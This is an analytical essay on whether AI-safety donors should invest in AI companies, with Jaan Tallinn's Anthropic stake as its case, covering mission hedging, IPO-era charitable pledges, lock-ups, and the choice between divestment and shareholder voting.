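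When the alternative was a portfolio of the world's shares and bonds, hedging did better only with these correlations:

| Yearly variation in AI progress | Correlation at which hedging wins |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 or more |
| 15% | 0.3 or more |
| 10% | 0.5 or more |
| Less than 10% | No plausible correlation |

Dickens also tried a portfolio tilted towards shares with traits linked to higher past returns, such as a low price relative to the company's value. Hedging then did worse even with optimistic assumptions.

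Borrowing explains most of this result. Dickens assumed that the AI basket returns 7 per cent a year with 25 per cent volatility, and the world portfolio 5 per cent with 9 per cent volatility. By simple arithmetic, a donor who borrows at 2 per cent until the world portfolio is as volatile as the AI basket can expect about 10.3 per cent. The AI basket has to make up the 3.3-point difference by paying out when money is most useful. With a correlation of 0.2 or 0.3, it often does not, and the standard portfolio can leave the donor richer even if AI advances quickly.

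A donor who can't borrow loses this advantage, and Dickens thought such donors should probably hedge. Hedging would also look better if AI progress became much less predictable early enough for donors to sell and spend before the most dangerous systems arrived. But hedging did worse with any reasonable inputs when he used a different account of what donors want, in which their wealth grows until advanced AI appears. He admitted that he had little justification for either account. He estimated a 70 per cent chance that AI safety donors should not hedge at the margin.

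His correlations are now old. In 2022 hardly any listed company earned most of its money from AI, and even Google's progress in AI had little effect on its share price. Anthropic's shares should follow AI progress more closely, but they have only just begun trading. Ámbito reports that they opened at $111.50 on 19 November 2026 and had fallen below $83 by 24 November. AI's prospects did not change that much in four trading days, so short-term price movements are a poor guide to the technology.

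The model also suggests that an investor's reason for buying shares may not justify keeping so many. Anthropic makes up about three-quarters of Tallinn's fortune, if CzechCrunch's figures are right. Holding one company's shares is riskier than holding shares in a range of companies, and Anthropic could lose to a competitor while AI as a whole advances quickly. His money would then be needed most, but his largest holding might be worth much less.

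### Hedging and betting

People often defend owning AI shares by saying that the market underrates AI. That is a bet on a high return, and it can make sense even if a donated dollar is equally useful in every future. Hedging is a separate reason to own the shares, and it can apply even if the market is right about AI.

Suppose a share costs $100 and will be worth $150 if AI advances quickly and $50 if it advances slowly. Investors generally consider the two equally likely, so the expected value is $100. A hedger can accept those odds and still buy the share because she wants the extra $50 if AI advances quickly. Someone placing a bet buys it because she thinks the chance of fast progress is 70 per cent, which makes the share worth $120. She would buy it just as readily to fund malaria nets as to fund AI safety.

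In Dickens's model, a small excess return on AI shares can outweigh the argument about hedging. If AI progress varies by 10 per cent and the correlation is 0.2, hedging does worse than the world portfolio, but AI shares do better if they beat the market by one percentage point a year. They need to beat the market by ten points to do better than the tilted portfolio under similarly unfavourable assumptions.

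The 260-fold gain on Tallinn's Anthropic shares is not evidence that hedging works. The market valued the company at less than $1 billion in 2021. Someone who buys the shares today, at a valuation above $1 trillion, can't expect a similar gain unless the market is still badly wrong about AI. The argument that worried investors see something others miss was much stronger when most venture firms were turning Anthropic down.

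### What Tallinn has given

In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (2020), Tallinn committed to giving at least 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency, in each year from 2020 to 2024. He published the results in *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* (2022) and in similar overviews for 2022, 2023 and 2024, each published the following year.

| Year | Commitment | Grants |
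|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $14.4 million | $22 million |
| 2022 | $19.9 million | $23 million |
| 2023 | $23.8 million | $44 million |
| 2024 | $42 million | $51 million |

He exceeded his commitment every year, and the grants in the table add up to $140 million. That total includes all his giving, so the amount for AI safety may be lower. Even so, this record is much better than a promise to give later. People who run safety projects have publicly thanked him for getting them started.

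However, Tallinn's giving has not yet grown with his wealth. By April 2025 he had made just over $4 million in grants for that year and had pledged at least $10 million to the 2025 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant rounds for him. The fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) puts the round's expected total at $34.92 million. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), some of the recommended grants might never be completed. For 2026 the fund estimated a total of $20 million to $40 million. Tallinn also gives outside these rounds, but the $140 million he gave over four years is less than 1 per cent of what his Anthropic shares were worth at the offering price.

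The main reason is that he couldn't easily sell them. When somebody asked in 2025 whether he had taken any profit out of Anthropic, he replied that illiquidity was "a big constraint to my philanthropy", and that investing in start-ups and redistributing the proceeds "does not work too well" if advanced AI comes very soon. He again mentioned liquidity, along with cryptocurrency prices, when a critic asked why the fund had been unable to make some grants its evaluators wanted.

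That answer and the formula for his pledge suggest that cryptocurrency paid for a good part of his giving in these years. His donations are good evidence that he gives money away, but they do little to show that investing in Anthropic has paid for AI safety, since he could probably have made most of the same grants without ever buying the shares.

The listing has not solved this problem for him yet. CzechCrunch reports that he still cannot sell, and his lock-up may last until November 2027.

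If Moskovitz's investment did pass through Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the gains may already belong to a charitable body, so he may not need to donate them. The remaining decisions are when to sell the shares and what to fund. The grant-maker also supports causes such as global health, so AI safety would not necessarily receive most of the money.

### What Anthropic's founders and staff have promised

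Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their shares, which KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values at $112 billion at the offering price. The pledge is voluntary and they can withdraw it, according to Dagens PS' *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. More than 60 current and former employees have also promised at least a tenth of their income through Giving What We Can, an organisation that collects such pledges.

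The company is contributing too. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* relays an estimate by the technology site TechCrunch, which leaves out the founders' personal pledge. It has three parts:

- About $80 billion of shares, or 5 per cent of the company, for Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund.
- About $23 billion of shares that employees have pledged to causes of their choice.
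- About $53 billion of shares that Anthropic has promised in order to match those pledges, at three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff.

These are estimates of future gifts at a share price of about $95. At the offering price of $83, the total would be roughly $136 billion. Some of the shares have already been donated. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* (2026) worked out from the prospectus that employees donated vested shares in August 2026 and that Anthropic matched them in October with about 28 million non-voting shares worth $2 billion. With a match of between one to one and three to one, employees must have given between 9 million and 28 million shares, so the combined gifts were worth roughly $2.7 billion to $4 billion.

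That is far more than Tallinn has ever given, but safety groups do not necessarily have billions to spend. UA.News notes that some of the shares may go to donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose donors recommend grants later. A donor can put shares into one and take the tax deduction years before a working charity receives anything.

The cash Anthropic has promised or paid so far is for purposes other than AI safety. The Public Benefit Fund's first commitment is $200 million to study how AI affects workers, and the company separately gave $50 million to the city of San Francisco.

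### How much money the listing released

Employees could sell some of their shares before the listing. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to 20 per cent of the shares of anyone who had worked there for two years, with a limit of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. In April 2026 it arranged another sale at $25.91 a share. The sellers included Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky.

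In the listing, each co-founder sold shares worth about $280 million at the offering price, or nearly $2 billion for all seven. If they donated the full pre-tax amount, they would fulfil less than 2 per cent of their pledge. KSL reported that at least one of them planned to donate within weeks.

Employees could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35 per cent after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most will have to schedule each sale in advance, and many will have to wait 60 days between making the plan and selling. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* calculates from the prospectus that employees and some other holders could sell up to 316 million shares on the first day and about 1.6 billion within 76 days. The first-day figure comes to $26 billion at the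 offering price, but it is a limit on sales and does not show how many shares people sold or what they did with the money.

KSL reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. So at the end of 2026, the listing had given employees and founders some cash, but it had not released Tallinn's shares or most of the pledged money. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told KSL that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

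### Money that arrives too late

Tallinn's third constraint, that his donations matter more if AI moves fast, conflicts with his admission that his shares are hard to sell. A one-year lock-up is only a nuisance if AI takes twenty years, but if it takes two, half the remaining time may pass before he can sell anything, and the groups he funds then have to hire people and do the work. So he may be able to use the least of the money in the futures where his shares are worth the most.

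An investor who manages to sell still has to work out when to give the money away and what to spend it on. In 2025 somebody asked Tallinn whether he had a plan for giving everything away before AI arrived. He said he had none, because he was very unsure when that would be. Even if he knew that money would stop mattering in two years, he wrote, "it's not obvious at all what to spend it on".

A defender can reply that a very large return can justify a high risk that the money arrives too late. If the money has only a one-in-ten chance of arriving in time to help, the break-even ratio in the first example falls from 196 to about 20, and the investment still does well. But an investor in 2021 did not know that he would get such a return, so he could justify much less risk of delay.

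Other donors who expect Anthropic's money later can also fill part of the gap by giving sooner. Suppose a charity will receive $1 million from others this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 could split it evenly between the two years or give it all now. The second $100,000 would raise this year's funding by 9 per cent, but next year's by only 1 per cent. If the charity needs money to hire and train people before the larger sum arrives, the donor should give it all now.

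This works only if the expected money arrives. FTX promised large sums to similar causes before it collapsed in 2022, and groups that had planned around its money had to find other funders or cut back.

### Too much money at once

The same example shows another weakness in the case for investing. The shares that make Tallinn rich also make Anthropic's founders and employees rich, and many of them want to fund the same work. Their donations are therefore largest when his are, so each extra dollar does less good.

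Suppose again that the good done by safety groups rises with the square root of their budget. If that budget grows a hundredfold, from $600 million to $60 billion, an extra dollar does a tenth as much good. That would cut the break-even ratio from 196 to about 20, even if all the money arrived in time. If there is also only a one-in-ten chance that it arrives in time, the ratio drops to about 2, close to the $2.20 of harm per dollar in the pessimistic estimate. Even a 260-fold return can therefore leave only a narrow margin if the donations are likely to arrive too late and safety groups already have large budgets.

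The square root is an assumption, and the true decline could be slower. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund published a list of grants its evaluators recommended beyond those Tallinn funded, which suggests good projects were still short of money at that level of funding. Safety groups could also spend much more on computing power than they do now. But evidence from spending tens of millions of dollars is a poor guide to spending tens of billions. Kumar Garg, whose organisation matches donors with scientific projects, told KSL that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

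Tallinn's donations may hold their value better than this suggests if he funds what other Anthropic shareholders avoid. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the employees' money will go to AI safety research and groups connected with effective altruism. People who work at a frontier company are less likely to fund campaigns to halt frontier development, so if Tallinn funds these campaigns, he supports work that his fellow shareholders probably wouldn't.

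### Grants that make things worse

Some donations may do harm, which would make *b* smaller or even negative. A technique for controlling a model can also make it more useful, so a company may earn more and train the next model sooner. A group may train safety researchers, many of whom then take jobs improving models at AI companies.

Tallinn takes seriously the risk that a grant could do harm. When a reader of his 2021 overview asked whether a certain kind of grant could be misused, he called negative side effects "a potential expected value spoiler" for nearly all work aimed at the distant future, because such work usually takes several steps to do any good. In 2025 he wrote that people in his fund's debates often discuss whether a grant might do more harm than good.

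Suppose that three-quarters of the money does good and one-quarter does an equal amount of harm per dollar. The net benefit is then half of what it would be if every grant helped. This halves the break-even ratio, so a ratio already down to 2 falls to 1. If the harmful quarter does three times as much damage per dollar as the rest does good, the net benefit is zero, and no return is high enough to justify the investment because higher profits only pay for more grants of both kinds.

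A donor can reduce this risk by funding work that is hard to turn into a better product, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, drafting laws or informing the public. These grants can fail in other ways, since a badly drafted law, for example, might protect companies from stricter ones. But they are less likely to speed up AI. Several of the policies Tallinn wants to support are meant to slow it down, including speed limits on AI development, certification of data centres and a global off-switch.

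### A field that lives on AI wealth

If much of the money for AI safety comes from AI shares, safety groups have a financial interest in those shares even if they own none. Unlike an individual shareholder's conflict of interest, this one also affects people who refused to invest. For example, a researcher who turned down Anthropic stock may depend on a grant from someone who accepted it.

Donors can influence the AI safety field without threatening anyone. Suppose two groups apply to a fund whose donors mostly hold Anthropic shares. One wants to study how language models work inside, which Anthropic also does, and the other wants to campaign for a ban on training larger models. The donors may sincerely think the first project is better. If enough donors think so, the first group hires and the second shrinks, and the field becomes less critical of AI companies even though nobody has changed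 their mind.

The best available reply is that Tallinn called for a moratorium despite his stake. In 2025 twelve people recommended grants for his fund's round, so his were not the only opinions that counted. That year a critic told him that his funding priorities were still too soft on AI companies and that he should support more direct opposition, such as local campaigns against large data centres. Tallinn thanked the critic and said the priorities were more than a year old and needed updating.

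But Tallinn is only one donor. The employees who are about to become major donors chose to work at Anthropic, so most of them presumably think it should exist. If they give far more than he does, the field will depend much more on people who want AI companies to be careful than on people who want them to stop.

The money could also disappear if AI shares fell. Shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost about 60 per cent of their value during 2022. If a safety group gets 80 per cent of its income from donors whose wealth is in AI shares, and those donors halve their giving when the shares halve in value, the group loses 40 per cent of its income. Tallinn's other source of money, cryptocurrency, might not help, because it tends to fall at the same time as technology shares.

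A believer in mission hedging would accept some of this risk. If AI shares crash because progress has stalled, the danger is further away and safety groups need less money. But shares can also crash because interest rates rise or because customers adopt AI more slowly than investors hoped. AI companies with large cash reserves could then continue their research while safety groups laid off staff. Those groups might also find it harder to persuade governments to act, since many people would take the crash as proof that warnings about AI were part of the hype.

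## Other rules a worried investor could follow

When Tallinn defended his invest-and-donate policy in 2025, he said he was open to improving it. His critics have suggested replacements, as have people arguing about their own savings. Some of these rules would keep the investor's money out of AI companies, while others would allow investment on stricter terms.

### Keeping money out

The simplest rule is to refuse all AI investments. In an online debate, one advocate of this rule compared AI safety donors who own AI shares to climate donors who invest in oil companies. The rule is hard to follow completely. At the time of that debate, seven large technology companies made up about 30 per cent of the S&P 500. A saver can choose a fund that leaves out technology companies, though it may still hold Amazon, Meta and Google. The advocate thought giving up index funds went too far.

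Leaving AI companies out of an index fund could also be expensive. Another participant imagined that AI transforms the economy and AI companies grow from 5 per cent of a stock index to half of it. A saver who had left them out would then have about half as much money as one who had kept them, and about a twentieth as much as one who had owned only AI companies.

A milder rule, which follows from Hillebrandt's warning about seed funding and the argument that early backers make the most difference, is to avoid early rounds and lead roles. An investor might wait until people with no interest in safety are competing to invest. At Anthropic, that could have meant waiting for the Series D, at a valuation of $18 billion. Allowing for dilution, the shares then rose perhaps fifty-fold by the public offering, about a fifth of Tallinn's 260-fold gain. But if displacement had risen from a half to nine-tenths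 by the Series D, each dollar invested would also have added only a fifth as much to the company's funds. The ratio of donations to extra company money would have been about the same, and the investor's name would have reassured fewer early recruits.

In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (March 2023), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz told readers not to invest in an AI company if it "could plausibly be funding constrained". He argued that, by default, investment gives a company more money and ambition, which speeds up AI. He called directly funding AI capabilities work "maximally bad". He made an exception for Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft (but not Facebook) because they had so much cash that their share prices hardly affected what they could spend.

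Anthropic clearly failed this test in 2021, when its founders had to cut their fundraising target. Today the answer depends on what "funding constrained" means. Anthropic has no shortage of willing investors. It raised more than $107 billion in November 2026, including $26 billion from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). But it has promised to spend several times that sum, and Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* reports that Goldman Sachs doesn't expect it to have a full year of positive free cash flow until 2030. Mowshowitz objects to investment because companies use the money to speed up AI, and Anthropic would still do more with more money, so it still fails the test.

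His exception for the technology giants has also become weaker. In a 2023 discussion of it, one reader took the industry's lay-offs as a sign that cash was no longer unlimited. The giants' spending on infrastructure has since grown enormously, so they may now care more about the cost of capital. But one participant in *Ethical AI investments?* noted that Microsoft had for years bought back more shares than it issued. A lower share price would have saved it money.

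A rule of buying only existing shares is easier to apply. Nearly all the shares in Anthropic's offering were new, so someone following this rule would have waited until they began trading. Even then, her purchase could have helped the company. Anthropic gave its banks an option to buy 147 million more shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic soars 34% to US$2 trillion valuation on Wall Street debut*. At the offering price, those shares would bring in about $12.2 billion. Banks usually sell such shares in advance. If the market price stays above the offering price, they use the option to buy the shares from the company. If it falls below, they can buy them more cheaply on the market, and the company gets nothing from the option. People who buy in the first few weeks support the price, which makes the company slightly more likely to get the money. A careful investor would wait until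 the option expires.

### Investing on stricter terms

One of Tallinn's critics proposed that an investor publish his concerns before he invests. This rule would also help outsiders hold the company's executives to account. The statement would be most useful if it named events that would change the investor's mind, such as the company releasing a model that had failed its own safety tests. Tallinn did not promise to publish such a statement. Outside AI, he could not remember worrying that a start-up would do more harm than good, so the rule would add little work to the rest of his investing.

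An investor who buys through a special-purpose vehicle could also insist that it pass votes through to its backers, which Dai's vehicle would not have done. A vote gives an investor less influence at Anthropic now than in 2021, because the co-founders' special share carries more votes than all the Class A shares, the kind sold to the public, combined. The co-founders also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some options, compared with the 980 million in the offering, according to Financial Express.

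Class A holders can sometimes decide an ordinary vote. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, if the seven founders cannot reach a majority among themselves, their special share generally follows the Class A vote. Shareholders have even less power over the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a design in which shareholders need a supermajority to override the trust, and the required supermajority grows over time.

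An investor could also hold the shares in a donor-advised fund or a foundation. Someone in the debate about divestment proposed this to remove the prospect of personal gain. The advocate of divestment replied that the donor would still be biased. However, the arrangement does stop the donor from changing his mind and keeping the money.

Money in a donor-advised fund may not reach charities soon, because American law sets no deadline for spending it, though it generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5 per cent of their assets each year. A donor worried about fast AI progress could commit to a much quicker schedule. He could also let people with no stake in the company decide when to sell. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a similar precaution, in which the company tries to insulate the trustees who choose its directors from any financial interest in it.

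### Agreements that bind only if enough people sign

In 2021, one of Tallinn's critics wished for coordination. This could have been a conditional agreement, in which each signer stays out of a funding round only if enough others sign before it closes.

An agreement to refuse can do more harm than good if it takes effect with too few signatures. In the earlier example of ten backers, if four are certain to refuse, a fifth should join them, because her refusal costs the company a further $1.12 million and she gives up donations and influence worth only $1 million. But if the agreement takes effect at five signatures, the fifth signature triggers all five refusals. Together they cost the company $3.1 million, while the signers give up $5 million. The agreement does more good than harm only with nine or more signers. At nine, it costs the company about $10 million and the signers $9 million.

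*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) finds a similar pattern when investors sell shares in polluting companies. As more investors sell, selling can become more worthwhile for the next one. Sometimes nobody selling and many selling are both stable outcomes, so one large investor who sells can lead others to sell.

They also pointed out that such promises are hard to keep. Once enough investors have promised to avoid polluting companies and some companies have cleaned up, each investor is tempted to buy the dirtier, more profitable shares. An AI investor who had signed an agreement might likewise quietly invest through a special-purpose vehicle. Norway's sovereign wealth fund regularly publishes its holdings, so outsiders can check whether it keeps its promises, but most individuals publish nothing. Signers could agree to disclose their holdings, or put down a deposit that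 goes to charity if they break the agreement.

### Comparing the rules

The table compares each rule with Tallinn's present policy.

| Rule | Company's funds | Implied endorsement | Freedom to criticise | Money for safety | Speed of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invest and donate (present policy) | Adds most in early rounds | Strong, especially for a lead investor | Reduced by the stake | Possibly very large | Slow |
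| Refuse all AI investments | Reduced unless others step in | None | Full | Only what other assets earn | Usually fast |
| Avoid early and lead roles | Adds little once investors are competing | Weaker | Reduced by the stake | Large if the company succeeds | Slow, but a shorter wait |
| Buy only existing shares, or only cash-rich firms | Adds very little | Weak | Reduced by the stake | Depends on the market return | Days if listed |
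| Publish concerns first | Same as present policy | Weaker | Better, since the criticism is already public | Same | Same |
| Insist on a vote | Same | Same | Little change | Same | Same |
| Use a foundation and commit donations | Same | Same | Somewhat better | More certain | Slow, then set by a schedule |
| Conditional agreement to refuse | Large cut if enough sign | None if it takes effect | Full if it takes effect | Profits lost if it takes effect | Usually fast if it takes effect |

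Some of these rules can go together. A late investor, for example, can also publish his concerns and put the shares in a foundation.

The choice between refusing all AI shares and buying only existing ones is close, because neither gives the company much money. Buying existing shares may leave an investor with more to donate, but it also gives them a reason to hope the company succeeds. For most people this bias does little damage, since nobody relies on their opinion of AI companies. A legislator's adviser or a well-known safety researcher should probably refuse even a modest stake.

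Mission hedging does not settle whether a worried investor should hold AI shares either. One participant in the debate about divestment argued that someone very pessimistic about making AI safe should prepare for futures in which AI progress slows, because only then do people have a chance. Such a person would hold assets that do well when AI shares crash, the opposite of Tallinn's position. The right hedge depends on whether a donated dollar does more good when AI is moving fast or when a slowdown has given people more time.

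An early backer's hardest choice is between refusing publicly and investing after publishing his concerns. Both would warn potential recruits, but refusing warns them more clearly, since people may conclude that an investor's worries weren't serious enough to stop him. A refusal also withholds money that the company may struggle to replace. Investing with published concerns is better only if his influence or later donations do enough good to outweigh these advantages. In 2021 nobody could count on a 260-fold return, and Tallinn has described little influence since, so a public refusal looks like the better rule for someone who thinks the company will probably do harm.

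### Leaving or staying to vote

A person who already owns shares can sell them or keep them and vote. Economists call these strategies exit and voice. In the model that Broccardo and colleagues use to compare them, a company can go on polluting, which does harm *h*, or pay a cost *d* to stop. Stopping is better for society if *h* is greater than *d*. Each investor gives other people's welfare a weight λ (lambda) between 0 and 1. A shareholder who owns a fraction *s* of the company votes to stop if

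λ × [*h* − (1 − *s*) × *d*] > *s* × *d*.

The left-hand side is the net gain to everyone else, multiplied by how much she cares about them, and the right-hand side is her own loss. If she owns a tiny fraction of the company, her loss is close to zero, so she votes to stop whenever *h* is greater than *d*, as long as she cares about others at all.

The economists illustrate this with the chemical company DuPont. In 1984 DuPont could have spent about $19 million to burn a toxic chemical, but it released the chemical into the Ohio River instead, at an estimated cost to society of $350 million. The Bronfman family owned about 20 per cent of DuPont and would have lost $3.8 million if the company had burned the chemical, so they would have favoured burning it only if their λ was above about 0.01. An investor with $500,000 spread across the whole American stock market would have lost 19 cents. The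 calculation is hypothetical, and there is no evidence that the family took part in the decision.

Selling works less well in the model because other investors buy the shares. If a fraction μ (mu) of investors refuse to hold polluting companies, the share price falls by only μ × *d*. An investor who knows this will never sell if λ × *h* is less than three-quarters of *d*. With DuPont's figures, nobody with a λ below 0.04 would sell, but a small, diversified shareholder with almost any λ above zero would vote to stop the pollution.

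The main result is that voting produces the best outcome for society if most investors care even slightly about other people. Selling generally does not, unless everyone cares a good deal. But if most investors are completely selfish, voting achieves nothing when stopping is worth the cost, and selling does at least as well.

Several of the model's assumptions fail for a private AI company. In the model, shareholders hold a binding vote and the majority wins. At Anthropic, however, FTX's shares had no vote, and the seven founders can outvote everyone else on ordinary matters. The economists acknowledge that voice is not feasible if somebody owns most of the votes or the company is private. They also predict that founders who expect shareholders to push for costly reforms may adopt unequal voting rights. Anthropic has five classes of common stock and sold only one to the public, according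 to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). But its founders could use their control to resist shareholders who want less caution, as well as those who want more.

Companies in the model also raise no new money after they start, so investors who leave can only lower the share price. Anthropic has raised new money almost every year. An investor who stays out of a funding round can leave the company with less to spend, which makes exit more powerful than in the model. This was most true in the early rounds, when other investors were hardest to find.

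Anthropic's large shareholders aren't diversified either. Tallinn has about three-quarters of his fortune in the company, so he is more like the Bronfmans than like the investor who would lose 19 cents. A costly precaution would hurt him far more than it would hurt a small shareholder, although charities would bear part of the loss if he gives the money away.

The model also assumes that everyone knows how much harm the company does and that the harm is spread too thinly to affect anyone much. AI investors disagree about the harm, and those who fear extinction expect it to affect them personally. Suppose a selfish shareholder values her life at $10 million and has $10,000 in Anthropic. She would lose $1,000 if a precaution cut the share price by a tenth, but she should still vote for it if it lowers her chance of dying by more than one in 10,000. Shareholders' support for caution therefore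 depends more on whether they believe the danger is real than on how kind they are.

Voting could in principle also help with competition between AI companies. The economists show that their result still holds when shareholders vote on every company at once. Someone whose index fund holds Anthropic, Google and Microsoft could support a slowdown at all three, which would cost each company less than slowing down alone. The vote would not cover OpenAI, which may list in 2027 according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), and it would achieve little at companies where founders control the votes.

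Shareholders have become more willing to support environmental and social proposals. At American companies, 3 per cent of such proposals won a majority in 2016, and 20 per cent did in the first half of 2021. Broccardo and colleagues also cite research in which companies reduced their toxic releases after activist investors targeted them with proposals. Those companies were listed and most shareholders could vote, so we can infer little from the findings about a start-up with a few backers.

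### What divestment did in South Africa

The campaign against apartheid, South Africa's system of racial segregation, is one of the best-studied examples of divestment. From the 1970s, American universities, churches and pension funds sold shares in companies that did business there. According to Broccardo and colleagues, the classic study, by Teoh, Welch and Wazzan in 1999, found that the divestment had no effect on the share prices of South African companies.

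Banks had a more visible effect. In 1985 Chase Manhattan stopped renewing short-term loans to South African borrowers. Other banks followed, and the government suspended repayments on much of the country's foreign debt. The banks feared political unrest as well as bad publicity, so the campaign was not solely responsible. Still, withholding new loans hurt the country in a way that selling old shares did not. A review cited by Broccardo and colleagues similarly finds that divestment has little lasting effect on the prices of listed shares, but that leaving other kinds of investment can affect valuations and the cost of capital.

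The campaign may have mattered more politically. Divestment made apartheid an issue on American campuses and in city councils, and in 1986 Congress imposed sanctions over President Reagan's veto. Nobody knows how Congress would have voted without the campaign, since violence in South Africa was also in the news. But Broccardo and colleagues give a plausible reason why divestment attracts attention. Newspapers cover a shareholder vote at most twice, when companies announce it and when they count the votes, but they can report on a divestment campaign each time a famous person or institution joins. Research on consumer boycotts suggests they succeed mostly by damaging a company's reputation rather than by reducing its sales.

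If several well-known investors publicly refused to fund frontier AI, they might draw similar attention to its dangers. But stigma does not always fall on the company that deserves it most. Anthropic recruits people who care about safety, so a campaign against it might drive away more staff than the same campaign would at a competitor whose employees are less worried. The economists warn that a campaign can succeed whether or not its goal is good for society.

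### Early backers, large donors and ordinary savers

An early backer should decide mainly on whether the company ought to exist. If he thinks it will probably make AI more dangerous, he should refuse publicly and try to organise a conditional agreement before the round closes. If he thinks it will make AI safer, he has a good reason to fund it, but he should publish his doubts, ask for a vote and let somebody else lead. He should not rely on the claim that others would supply the money unless he has seen their offers.

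A large donor who already owns the shares would take no money back from the company by selling them to another investor, so he mainly has to consider his own bias, the risk of holding so much in one company, and how soon safety groups need the money. A foundation with independent trustees and a fixed timetable for sales would help with all of these. He should also keep some money outside AI shares, as Tallinn does by holding cryptocurrency, so that he can make grants before a lock-up ends or after a crash.

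An ordinary saver may come to own Anthropic shares through an index fund without choosing to. An analytics firm quoted by Khaleej Times estimated that index-tracking funds would buy up to 30 per cent of the shares in the offering by the end of 2026. If she has $50,000 in a fund and Anthropic makes up 1 per cent of it, her stake is $500. Selling the fund would barely affect Anthropic and could leave her much poorer in retirement.

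She would do better to find out how her fund votes. Broccardo and colleagues argue that moving savings between funds can be more effective than selling shares in particular companies, because it gives more votes to the manager of the fund she joins and fewer to the manager of the one she leaves. Some fund managers also let clients choose how they vote. If she wants to avoid paying for AI development, she should look at her spending as well. Anthropic receives nothing when her fund buys its shares from another investor, but a $20-a-month subscription to its chatbot gives it $240 a year.
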